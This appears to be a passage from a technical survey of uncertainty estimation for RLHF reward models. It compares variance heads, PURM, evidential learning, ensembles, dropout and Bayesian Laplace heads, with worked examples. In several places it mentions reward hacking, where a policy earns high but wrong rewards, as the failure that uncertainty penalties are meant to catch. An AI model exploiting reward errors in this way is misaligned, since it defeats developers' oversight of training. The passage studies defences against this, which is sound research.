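Lou and colleagues set this expectation to zero. The draws $\alpha_w$ average zero, so the step would be valid if the rest of the expression did not depend on them. But $r_w$ contains $\alpha_w$, so the noise is also inside the sigmoid.

The effect appears in a simplified case where $\alpha_w$ is either +1 or −1. The rejected response's reward is fixed at 0, and the chosen response's reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The sampled reward is then 2 or 0, and $1-\sigma$ is 0.12 or 0.50. Multiplying by $\alpha_w$ gives 0.12 and −0.50, which average −0.19. The gradient is the negative of this average, +0.19, so gradient descent reduces the standard deviation. The two draws don't cancel because the low one produces a larger correction than the high one.

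Stein's lemma gives the result for Gaussian draws. For a standard Gaussian $\alpha$ and a smooth function $g$, the lemma states that $\mathbb{E}[\alpha\, g(\alpha)] = \mathbb{E}[g'(\alpha)]$. Applied to the expression above, it yields

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log s_w} = s_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))\big], \qquad z = r_w - r_l$$

Every factor on the right is positive. The rejected response has the same gradient with $s_l^2$ in place of $s_w^2$, so each comparison pushes both variances down. URM-Reg has the same problem.

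The gradient shrinks each variance toward zero, but at different rates, because it contains the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. This factor is 0.25 when two rewards are equal and about 0.01 when the model gives the winner a 99% probability. For a given starting variance, the spread therefore shrinks fastest on the closest pairs. If a developer stopped training early, the variances could be larger on easy comparisons than on contested ones, which is the opposite of what a useful uncertainty signal requires.

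### Averaging before taking the logarithm

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), a generalisation of the Bradley-Terry reward model that dates from 2025, uses the same ingredients in a different order. It treats the two rewards as random and asks how probable the rater's choice is once all possible draws are taken into account. The difference between two independent Gaussian rewards is itself Gaussian, with mean $m = \mu_w - \mu_l$ and variance $v = s_w^2 + s_l^2$. The probability of the choice is the average of the sigmoid over that distribution:

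$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,m,\,v)\,dz, \qquad L_{\text{PURM}} = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

The sampled loss takes the logarithm of the preference probability for each draw and then averages. PURM averages the probabilities first and then takes one logarithm, which is ordinary maximum likelihood for a choice that depends on unobserved rewards. With zero variance, both reduce to the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

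The order matters most when the model ranks a pair wrongly. The table below uses mean gaps of +1, where the model agrees with the rater, and −1, where it disagrees.

| Mean gap and variance of the difference | Probability of the rater's choice | PURM loss | Sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap +1, variance 0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gap +1, variance 4 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Gap −1, variance 0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
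| Gap −1, variance 4 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 1.64 |

A larger variance raises the PURM loss on the correctly ordered pair and lowers it on the misordered one, but it raises the sampled loss on both.

This holds for every gap. Differentiating the averaged sigmoid with respect to the variance gives

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial v} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma''(z)\big]$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative for positive $z$ and positive by the same amount at $-z$. A Gaussian centred above zero puts more weight on positive $z$, so the expectation of $\sigma''$ is negative. More variance then makes the observed choice less likely, so training reduces the variance. For a Gaussian centred below zero, the expectation is positive and training increases the variance. In this model, more variance can only move the predicted probability towards 50%.

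Suppose the mean gap stays at 1 across many similar pairs and raters pick the response with the higher mean 65% of the time. The upward and downward pushes on the variance then balance at about 4. If the language model is large enough to memorise its training pairs, it orders nearly all of them correctly and almost nothing pushes the variance up, so the variances become too small, as they do for a head that memorises single ratings.

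Pairs with equal means give the variance no gradient. When the gap in means $m$ is 0, the probability is 50% at any variance, so a response that splits raters evenly against an equally good rival contributes nothing directly to learning the variance. At a gap of 1 and a variance near zero, the probability changes at a rate of about 0.20 per unit of gap and about −0.05 per unit of variance, so training fits the comparisons mostly by adjusting the means.

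PURM's developers call its objective closed-form, but the average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no elementary formula, so the code has to approximate it. One approach is to draw $K$ values of $z$ and use

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma(z_k)\Big)$$

With $K = 1$, the formula reduces to the sampled Bradley-Terry loss, which shrinks the variance. In the misordered example with a variance of 4, a single draw gives an expected loss of 1.64 instead of 1.04. The excess falls to about 0.04 with ten draws and 0.004 with a hundred. Because the integral has only one dimension, a fixed grid can replace the random draws. In this example, a grid of nine points gives the probability correctly to three decimal places. Taking the mean of the logarithms instead of the logarithm of the mean causes the same shrinkage as $K = 1$, however many draws are used.

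### One percentage and many possible fits

The data may not determine the variance, even when the loss can raise and lower it. In the example with 65% agreement, the model could match that rate either by keeping the gap at 1 and raising the variance to 4, or by leaving the variance at zero and shrinking the gap to 0.62.

A standard approximation makes the trade-off explicit:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

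Suppose raters prefer the first response 70% of the time. A gap of 0.85 with no variance fits this rate. So does a gap of 1.69 with a variance of 7.6, because the square root is then 2, which halves the gap. A gap of 3.39 with a variance of 38 also fits. Asking a thousand more raters would establish the 70% more precisely, but all three combinations would still fit.

The same problem affects the whole dataset. A developer could double every mean and replace every response's variance $v$ with $4v + 3.8$ without changing any predicted preference, to the accuracy of the approximation. Two responses with variances of 0.5 and 2 would then have variances of 5.8 and 11.8. Their order stays the same, but the second variance is now about twice the first instead of four times. The absolute size of a variance learned from comparisons therefore means little, and a threshold set on one trained model may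 not suit another.

Comparisons also provide little information about which response in a pair has the more uncertain reward. The likelihood depends on the two variances only through their sum, so shifting variance from one response to the other leaves it unchanged. The arbitrary zero point of the means causes less trouble. Liu, Shi and Sun suggest adding a normalisation constraint or interpreting the model only through the rankings it produces, but neither remedy helps with the variances.

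Suppose, for example, that response A has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and response B has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The variance of the difference is 0.16 + 2.25 = 2.41, and the model predicts that 61% of raters will prefer B. Swapping the two standard deviations makes A the more uncertain response, but the variance of the difference and the prediction stay the same. A developer therefore cannot determine from this comparison alone whether to send A or B to human raters.

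Changing the shape of the distribution does not remove the ambiguity. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the Gaussian with a discrete distribution over quality levels, so the chance that one response outranks another is a finite sum that can be computed without sampling. But suppose A always gets a 3, while B gets a 2 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3. A wins 70% of the time, and all the uncertainty is in B's score. A also wins 70% of the time if B always gets a 3 and A gets a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 2 with probability 0.3, even though all the uncertainty is now in A's score.

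A richer reward distribution has more parameters to estimate from the same comparisons. In *PRISM*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues argue that a single score mixes legitimate differences in preference with the evaluator's own uncertainty. They model the reward as a mixture of several Gaussians. The Gaussians are meant to represent conflicting preferences, and their variances indicate how far to trust the reward during optimisation.

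The distinction is sensible, since two groups of readers with firm and opposite tastes differ from one group that cannot decide. But it is hard to distinguish these cases using anonymous comparisons. If 71% of raters see a reward difference of +4 and the other 29% see −4, the first response wins 70% of the time. A single Gaussian, or a single reward difference with no variance, can produce the same win rate. The mixture can therefore separate the cases only through patterns across many pairs and assumptions built into the model.

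### Information that narrows the possibilities

The variance is easier to determine when the same response appears in several comparisons. Psychologists have studied this problem since Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgement, which in its general form gives each item a Gaussian with its own mean and variance. The most common simplification sets all the variances equal. This avoids having to estimate a separate variance for each item, but it also removes the information that an uncertainty-aware head is meant to supply.

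Suppose raters prefer response A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The expected result for A against C depends on where the variance lies:

| Variance of each response | Expected preference for A over C |
|---|---|
| 7.6 for B, none for A and C | 97% |
| Equal for all three, including zero | 84% |
| 7.6 for A and for C, none for B | 78% |

When B alone is uncertain, its noise pulls the win rates in the first two comparisons toward 50%, so they understate the gap between A and C. The direct comparison between A and C doesn't involve B, so it shows the full gap. A result near 97% would be good evidence that B is the uncertain response.

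The second and third rows are much harder to tell apart. Even if the two 70% figures were exact, distinguishing 84% from 78% at two standard errors would take about 140 independent judgements of A against C. An 84% result would also not determine the overall level of variance, since zero variance for all three responses fits as well as any other shared value.

Counting unknowns and measurements gives a rough minimum for the number of responses per prompt. With $n$ responses there are $n$ means and $n$ variances, but the zero point and the scale are arbitrary, which leaves $2n-2$ unknowns. Comparing every pair of responses gives $n(n-1)/2$ percentages. Three responses give three percentages for four unknowns, four give six percentages for six unknowns, and five give ten percentages for eight unknowns. Testing the fit requires more percentages than unknowns, so it takes at least five responses.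 Even five responses don't determine the variances if their means are all equal, because every comparison then comes out at 50% whatever the variances are.

Many preference datasets have two responses per prompt and one recorded choice between them. Each response then appears in only one comparison, so the head has to learn its variance from comparisons of similar responses, through the network's shared weights. If responses with invented citations sometimes win easily and sometimes lose badly, the head can learn to give similar responses a high variance. This may work well for common kinds of response, but the learned variance describes a type of response rather than an individual one, and it is least reliable for unusual responses with few similar examples in the data.

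Repeated labels can help in another way if the same rater answers twice. PURM's model draws each reward from a Gaussian, and the sigmoid then adds more randomness, so a rater sometimes picks the response with the lower drawn reward. Suppose the Gaussian draw represents a rater's lasting taste and the sigmoid represents passing inconsistency. Two answers from the same rater would then agree 58% of the time with a gap of 0.85 and no variance, 79% with a gap of 1.69 and a variance of 7.6, and 96% with two opposed groups of raters at +4 and −4. All three fits predict the same 70% preference overall, but a few dozen raters answering twice would be enough to distinguish the first two. This requires that raters don't just repeat a remembered answer and that the dataset records who gave each label.

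Regularisation, which penalises extreme weights or outputs, also selects one of the many possible fits, although it adds no evidence. If a head outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation, a penalty that pulls this output towards zero favours a standard deviation of 1 for every response. The difference between two responses then has a variance of 2, and a 70% preference implies a gap of about 1.13. A penalty on the variance itself would instead favour a gap of 0.85 with no variance. Where the data are uninformative, the starting values and the length of training also influence the variance.

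Ratings are a more direct remedy because they fix both the zero point and the scale. If four raters score a response 4, 4, 3 and 1, they still disagree whatever units are used. A developer with many comparisons and a small set of responses rated by several people could train on both, using the ratings to determine the variances. Lou and colleagues were therefore right to use ratings to get a usable variance, although their proof was wrong.

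### PURM's overlap measure

PURM's measure of uncertainty does not use the variance directly. It compares the reward distribution of one response with those of other responses and averages the overlap. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap of two distributions $p$ and $q$, is the integral of $\sqrt{p(r)\,q(r)}$ over all rewards $r$. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. For two Gaussians it is

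$$BC = \sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

The average over the other responses is high when many of them could plausibly have the same reward. Calculating it from the means and standard deviations takes little computation, and PURM's developers report that it needs fewer than ten lines of code. It also has an advantage over the raw variance because it stays the same when all means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same number.

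But it still has the identifiability problem. Of the two fits to a 70% preference, the one with no variance has an overlap of 0, and the one with a variance of 7.6, divided equally between the responses, has an overlap of 0.91, so the same ratings are compatible with almost no uncertainty and with almost the maximum.

The coefficient is also symmetric, so if A and B are the only two responses, both receive an uncertainty equal to their overlap, 0.68, even though B's standard deviation is almost four times A's. Adding more responses can give A and B different uncertainties, but these then depend on which responses the developer includes.

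The table gives each response's overlap with a single reference distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

| Mean reward | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

In the first row, responses with standard deviations of 5 and 0.2 count as equally uncertain, because the coefficient treats a distribution five times as wide as the reference the same as one a fifth as wide. A developer who flagged responses with high overlap would flag the one with a standard deviation of 1 before either of them.

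Extreme scores are a more serious problem for reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 at a mean of 0, 0.61 at a mean of 2, and 0.04 at a mean of 5. The response with a mean of 5 counts as nearly certain only because its score is far from the others. Increasing its standard deviation raises the overlap to a peak of about 0.49, at a standard deviation of about 5, and then lowers it. The response therefore counts as less uncertain than an ordinary response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, no matter how large its own standard deviation is.

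The measure is reasonable for deciding how clearly a response ranks above or below others. If a response's predicted reward distribution doesn't overlap with any other, its rank is clear, provided that the predicted distributions are right. Reward hacking produces high predicted rewards that are wrong, so a clear rank is unreliable in the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

PURM's developers subtract an uncertainty penalty during PPO and report that it delays reward hacking, but the effect of an overlap-based penalty depends on the comparison set. If the set is fixed and comes from the starting model, the overlap tends to fall as the policy's rewards rise above those in the set, so the penalty weakens as the risk of reward hacking grows. If the set comes from the current policy, all the rewards rise together and the overlap can stay high. For example, two responses with mean rewards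 of 10.0 and 10.5 and standard deviations of 1 overlap by 0.97, even if the model has seen thousands of similar responses and scores both correctly.

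## Detecting gaps in the model's knowledge with several heads or a Bayesian head

During reinforcement learning, a policy can begin to produce responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers can use predictive variance to flag these responses only if it rises for them, and a single variance head does not guarantee this. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they therefore usually train several heads, or calculate how well the data determine the weights of a single head.

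### Why one variance head is weak evidence of ignorance

URM's head predicts the logarithm of the standard deviation as a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state. Training fits the weights to the responses in the dataset, and the head extends the same linear trend to all other responses. Suppose responses differ along one direction of the hidden state, and all the training responses lie between 0 and 1 on it. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 at 0 and 1.0 at 1, the predicted standard deviation doubles with every unit. It is 16 at position 5 and 0.03 at position −4, so a developer would flag the first response and trust the second, although both are 4 units from the nearest training response.

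The predicted variance also doesn't measure how much data supports a prediction. If raters' scores have a true variance of 1.5, a well-fitted head should predict about 1.5 whether it was trained on a hundred ratings or a million. If the network memorises its ratings, the predicted variance can even be near zero where the network has the least data.

Lou and colleagues found that URM's head predicted much higher variance for numerical calculations than for ordinary data. They used calculations as a stand-in for unfamiliar input because language models are known to be weak at them. But a subject that language models find hard isn't necessarily missing from their training data, and the result covers only one kind of input. The variance could fall on other kinds of unfamiliar responses.

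### Can a head learn to report its own ignorance?

A head could instead output a distribution over distributions, called a second-order prediction. For a coin, this would be a spread of plausible values for its chance of landing heads. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a Bayesian who started out considering all values equally likely would estimate that chance at roughly 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation would be 0.014.

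Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that ordinary training doesn't produce this behaviour. Let $\theta$ be the chance of heads, drawn from the predicted distribution, and let $y$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\theta-y)^2\big] = (\bar\theta-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

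where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of $\theta$. The variance only adds to the loss, so the best prediction puts all its probability on 0.7 after ten tosses as well as after a thousand. The same algebra removes the variance in URM-Reg. Bengs and colleagues prove that the collapse also occurs with other common losses, including the logarithmic loss.

The usual remedy adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for predicting a narrow distribution, so the reported uncertainty depends on $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the fitted distribution, which in their setup is 0 for a single point and 9.97 for a flat distribution. The entropy was 0 with $\lambda = 0.00001$, 4.87 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 8.19 with $\lambda = 10$. More tosses lowered the larger figures, but after 100,000 tosses the entropy was still 4.87 with $\lambda = 10$.

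In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extend the objection to regression, which includes predicting ratings. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, no loss computed from single outcomes is lowest when a second-order prediction matches the learner's beliefs. An outcome can be used to check whether the predicted average was good, but not how unsure the learner should have been about it. They conclude that measuring epistemic uncertainty requires a Bayesian approach with a prior. The objection doesn't affect a Gaussian head that only predicts the spread of ratings, since the Gaussian likelihood rewards the correct spread.

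Evidential heads try to report ignorance from a single network. According to Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, their proponents claim that they need only one pass through the network, detect unfamiliar inputs well and separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For ratings, the head has four outputs, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\gamma$ is the predicted rating (the other symbols are unrelated to their earlier uses). The uncertainties are

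$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}$$

so $\nu$ acts like a count of the observations behind the mean. With $\nu = 2$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 3$, the aleatoric variance is 1.5 and the epistemic variance 0.75. With $\nu = 0.5$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1.5$, the values are reversed. Yet both settings give every possible rating the same probability, because the likelihood depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+1/\nu)$. The ratings therefore can't determine the split.

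The training loss also contains a penalty, $|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$, which differs between the two settings. For an error of one point, it is 7 in the first and 4 in the second. Training therefore favours attributing uncertainty to ignorance, most strongly where errors are large, even if the errors come from raters who disagree.

Shen and colleagues find a related fault in evidential classifiers. For many common losses, the width of the target distribution is fixed by a constant in the loss, not by the amount of data. With a constant of 10, the target for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.13, which is appropriate after ten tosses but far too large after ten million. They conclude that these methods measure uncertainty poorly, even though they often detect unfamiliar inputs. They propose training several models on resampled data, then training one evidential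 model to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Scoring then requires only one model, but training still requires an ensemble.

A poor measure of uncertainty can still be useful for flagging. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that it is not, but point out that detecting unfamiliar data or choosing examples to label requires only relative uncertainty. Similarly, a developer who discards the most uncertain tenth of responses only needs to rank them correctly by uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accordingly treats evidential learning as a heuristic, and prevents collapse by stopping training early and penalising narrow distributions. The ranking still has to be tested on data, and *Can we trust our models?* (2026) notes a lack of principled tools for checking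 epistemic estimates.

Collecting two independent labels for each input gets around part of the objection. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict both labels together and uses their covariance to measure the gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a reward model can't tell correct programs from faulty ones, and raters give every correct program a 4 and every faulty one a 0. If half the programs are correct, the ratings have a variance of 4. Two ratings of the same program always match, so their covariance is also 4, and all the variance comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. If each rater instead gave every program a 4 or a 0 at random with equal probability, the variance would still be 4 but the covariance would be 0. HelpSteer 2 has several ratings per response, so a developer could try this on rewards. However, the covariance is guaranteed to measure these gaps only if the model's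 predictions of label pairs are calibrated, which training doesn't ensure on responses unlike the training data.

### Ensembles and dropout

Disagreement among the heads of an ensemble can reveal gaps in the model's knowledge because the training data constrain the heads only in some directions. Suppose several linear heads start from different random weights. Training pulls their weights together along directions of the hidden state in which the training responses differ, but leaves the weights at their random starting values along directions in which the responses never differ. A response far along one of these unconstrained directions therefore gets a different reward from each head. The spread of the rewards thus depends on what the training data cover in a way that the output of a variance head does not.

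The reward is the average of the $K$ members' rewards, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation $u$. With only a few members, $u$ is a rough estimate. If the members' rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the typical error of $u$ is about 50% of its true value with three members and about 16% with twenty.

A full ensemble trains $K$ complete reward models. Lou and colleagues built their ensemble, URME, from three URMs with different random seeds, initial head weights and batches of training data. Each URM has 8 billion parameters, so the ensemble has 24 billion, and scoring a response takes a full pass through all three models. The models can learn different hidden states, although they all start from the same existing reward model.

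Several small heads on one frozen backbone (the language model underneath) need much less compute. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. With hidden states of 4,096 entries, the heads add about 11 million weights, and the backbone processes each response only once. A penalty keeps each head's weights close to their random starting values, so that the heads remain different where the data allow it. But if the backbone gives a good and a bad response nearly the same hidden state, no head can distinguish them, and all the heads may predict nearly the same wrong reward.

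In a LoRA ensemble, each member can adjust the backbone without copying it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* trains eight sets of adapters, each with its own linear head. The adapters take little storage, but they change the calculations inside the backbone, so scoring a response takes eight passes.

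Dropout at test time can estimate uncertainty with only one trained model. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal values, normally only during training. If it stays on while the model scores a response, repeated runs give different rewards, and their standard deviation serves as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random dropout masks just before the output layer of a DPO-trained policy. The policy's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the response is under the trained policy than under the starting model, so scoring requires both models.

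With a linear value head, the effect of dropout has a simple formula. If dropout removes each entry of the hidden state with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to compensate, then

$$\text{variance of the reward} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i h_i)^2$$

where $w_i$ are the head's weights and $h_i$ the entries of the hidden state. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. If a larger dataset led to the same weights, the variance would stay the same. The chosen rate, on the other hand, matters a great deal, since raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 with the same weights multiplies the variance by 11. Dropout in a deeper layer doesn't follow this formula, but a developer still has to choose its rate.

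### URME's two measures

Lou and colleagues calculate uncertainty from their three URMs in two ways:

$$u_1 = \max_{i,j}\big(r^{(i)} - r^{(j)}\big), \qquad u_2 = \max_i \big\lVert \Sigma^{(i)} \big\rVert_F$$

The largest reward gap, $u_1$, is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards that the members assign to a response. The largest covariance norm, $u_2$, uses the variances that each member predicts for the five attributes. Each member's norm is the square root of the sum of its five squared variances, and $u_2$ is the largest of these norms.

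The reward gap captures epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on disagreement between members. The covariance norm, $u_2$, doesn't depend on disagreement between the members' means, so it is mainly a cautious estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, although Lou and colleagues, following earlier work on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, say that it captures both kinds. For example, if three heads that each predict one attribute have means of 2.0, 2.2 and 5.0 and variances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is 3.0 and the norm is 0.6. If the third mean were 2.1, the gap would fall to 0.2 but the norm would stay at 0.6. The norm reflects epistemic uncertainty only when unfamiliar input happens to raise a member's predicted variance, as it did on the numerical calculations, where both measures rose.

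The reward gap also grows with the size of the ensemble. If the members' rewards follow a Gaussian, the expected gap is 1.7 standard deviations with three members and 3.1 with ten, so a threshold chosen for URME would flag far more responses in a larger ensemble.

### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian head has one set of best weights and a measure of how precisely the data determine them. In *RewardUQ*'s version, the backbone is frozen and the head is linear. Under a Gaussian prior, the weights are probably close to zero. Training on comparisons then finds the most probable weights given the prior and the data.

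The exact distribution of plausible weights has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the best weights, whose width depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from them. If a small change to the weights would make the observed choices much less likely, the data determine the weights precisely. If the fit barely changes, many values remain plausible. The matrix $H$ records this curvature:

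$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} q\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Here $z^+$, $z^-$ and $z$ are the last hidden states of the chosen response, the rejected response and the response being scored, $q$ weights each comparison, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. $H$ adds up the information from the training comparisons about each direction of the hidden state. The uncertainty $u$ is small if $z$ lies along directions for which many comparisons provide information, and large otherwise.

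For example, suppose the hidden state has two entries, $\lambda$ and $q$ are 1, and the training data contain 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the first entry only. $H$ then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with hidden state (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Adding three comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the second entry only would reduce the uncertainty of (0, 1) from 1 to 0.5. Doubling a hidden state doubles $u$, so $u$ can't shrink as a response moves further from zero along an untested direction, as an extrapolated variance can.

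The prior affects the result, as Bengs and colleagues say it must, but it matters less as data accumulate. In the example, doubling $\lambda$ changes 101 to only 102 for the well-tested direction.

In the exact formula, the weight $q$ peaks at 0.25 when the model predicts a 50% preference and falls towards zero as the prediction becomes more certain. *RewardUQ* leaves $q$ out because it changes whenever the head does, so updating $H$ as new labels arrive would take a lot of computation. Without $q$, every comparison counts at least four times as heavily as in the exact formula, so where the data outweigh the prior, $u$ is at most half the value the exact formula gives. *RewardUQ* also forms intervals by multiplying $u$ by 0.5 for the Bayesian head but by 2 for the small heads and for dropout, so the raw values are not comparable between methods.

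Without the weights $q$, $H$ depends only on which responses were compared, not on which ones raters chose. The uncertainty is therefore the same whether raters were unanimous or evenly split, and a developer who also wants to measure raters' disagreement needs a separate variance output.

With 4,096 entries per hidden state, $H$ contains 16.8 million numbers, which take up about 67 megabytes. The developer inverts it once, and each score then needs about 17 million extra multiplications, very little compared with a pass through the backbone. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds the Laplace approximation to an already trained reward model without changing its architecture or training procedure. Its head has only about 512 parameters, so the matrix is smaller. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based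 Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also uses the name Uncertainty-aware Reward Model, but its Bayesian method estimates uncertainty for paired responses and is unrelated to the URM of Lou and colleagues.

### The offset trap

Disagreement between reward models trained on comparisons can be meaningless, because comparisons leave the zero point of the rewards free. Suppose three models give two responses, A and B, these rewards:

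| | Reward for A | Reward for B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The variance of B's reward is 58, but the variance of the difference between the two responses' rewards is only 0.003. The models agree almost perfectly on that difference, which is the only thing they could learn from their training data. A developer who used the variance of individual rewards would flag both responses unnecessarily.

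Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings, and scored the pairs in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. For each pair, they calculated the variance across the ten models of the accepted response's score and of the difference between the accepted and rejected responses' scores. Their *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives the same example of ten models scoring one response, with an ensemble of fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2B-it, a small language model.

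| RewardBench category | Median score variance | Median difference variance | Mean score variance | Mean difference variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The median score variances, from 3.81 to 5.14, correspond to standard deviations of about 2 points and suggest that the models disagree considerably in every category, but nearly all the apparent disagreement about reasoning responses is common to both responses in a pair. If the errors in the two responses' scores were independent and equally large, the variance of the difference would be about twice the score variance. Its mean on reasoning would then be about 9.4, but the measured mean is 0.09, about 1% of that. On chat, the measured mean is 28% of the value expected under the same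 assumption.

Score variance and disagreement about preferences also rank the categories differently. Reasoning has a higher score variance than chat, so a filter based on score variance would tend to remove reasoning responses first, even though the models disagree much more about chat preferences.

The low figure for reasoning doesn't prove that the preferences are reliable. A correct program and a version with one bug can have almost identical text, so each model may give them almost identical scores, and the variance of the difference would be small because the differences are small. A developer should compare the standard deviation of the difference with the average size of the difference. A standard deviation of 0.1 is reassuring if the average difference is 2, but not if it is 0.05.

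Subtracting each model's average reward over a common set of responses removes an offset that is the same for all prompts. Offsets can also vary from prompt to prompt, so it is safer to centre the rewards within each prompt:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y_j) = r_k(x,y_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_k(x,y_i)$$

The developer then calculates the disagreement from the centred rewards $\tilde r_k$ of the $n$ responses to prompt $x$. Centring doesn't affect the choice between those responses, since adding a constant to all their rewards doesn't change which is best. Banerjee and colleagues make the same point about training a policy, whose probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1. With only two responses, both always get the same uncertainty, because their centred rewards are half the difference between the original rewards, with opposite signs. The developer needs more than two responses per prompt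 to find out which one the models disagree about.

*RewardUQ* centres the rewards during training by penalising $(r(y^+) + r(y^-))^2$ for every pair. Rewards of 3.0 and 3.6 have a penalty proportional to 43.6, while −0.3 and 0.3 incur no penalty and predict the same preference. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked, although its search selected no centring penalty for some backbones. The method works for single responses, but the rewards may not be centred when the prompts are unfamiliar. It also pulls the average of every pair towards zero, even when both responses are excellent, which makes the rewards unsuitable for comparing answers to different prompts.

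A Bayesian head has the same problem in a different form. Suppose the hidden states in the earlier example have a third entry that is 1 for every response. This entry cancels in every comparison, so $H$ contains only the prior for that direction. The uncertainties of the two responses rise from 0.10 and 1 to 1.00 and 1.41, which reduces the ratio between them from 10 to about 1.4. Replacing $z$ with the difference between two hidden states solves this and gives the uncertainty of the difference in reward.

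URME's members learn from HelpSteer 2 ratings, which give them a common zero point and scale, so a gap of 3 points between two members mostly reflects disagreement about quality.

### Choosing a method

The table gives approximate costs for a backbone with 8 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 entries, using the ensemble sizes above.

| Method | Extra storage | Cost of scoring a response |
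|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of 3 | 16 billion weights | 3 full passes |
| 8 LoRA adapters | A small fraction of the backbone | 8 full passes |
| 20 small heads | 11 million weights | 1 pass |
| Dropout on a value head, 20 masks | None | 1 pass and 20 runs of the head |
| Bayesian linear head | 16.8 million numbers | 1 pass and a matrix product |

The methods that freeze the backbone take little compute, but they depend on hidden states that already separate good responses from bad ones. *RewardUQ* finds that the Bayesian head and the small heads benefit greatly from a backbone already trained as a reward model. They do worse than LoRA and dropout when the backbone is a general-purpose language model.

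A developer who already has a good reward model can therefore start with a Bayesian head, which requires no retraining if the head is linear and the original comparisons are available. If they aren't, $H$ has to be computed from other data. The uncertainty then measures what that data doesn't cover, and may be high for responses that the backbone represents well. In *RewardUQ*, for example, the specialised backbones had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, but some of the heads on top of them were trained on only about 62,000. Small heads on the same backbone are a good alternative when a linear head doesn't fit the preferences well enough. If the developer has ratings, each head can also predict a variance to capture disagreement among raters.

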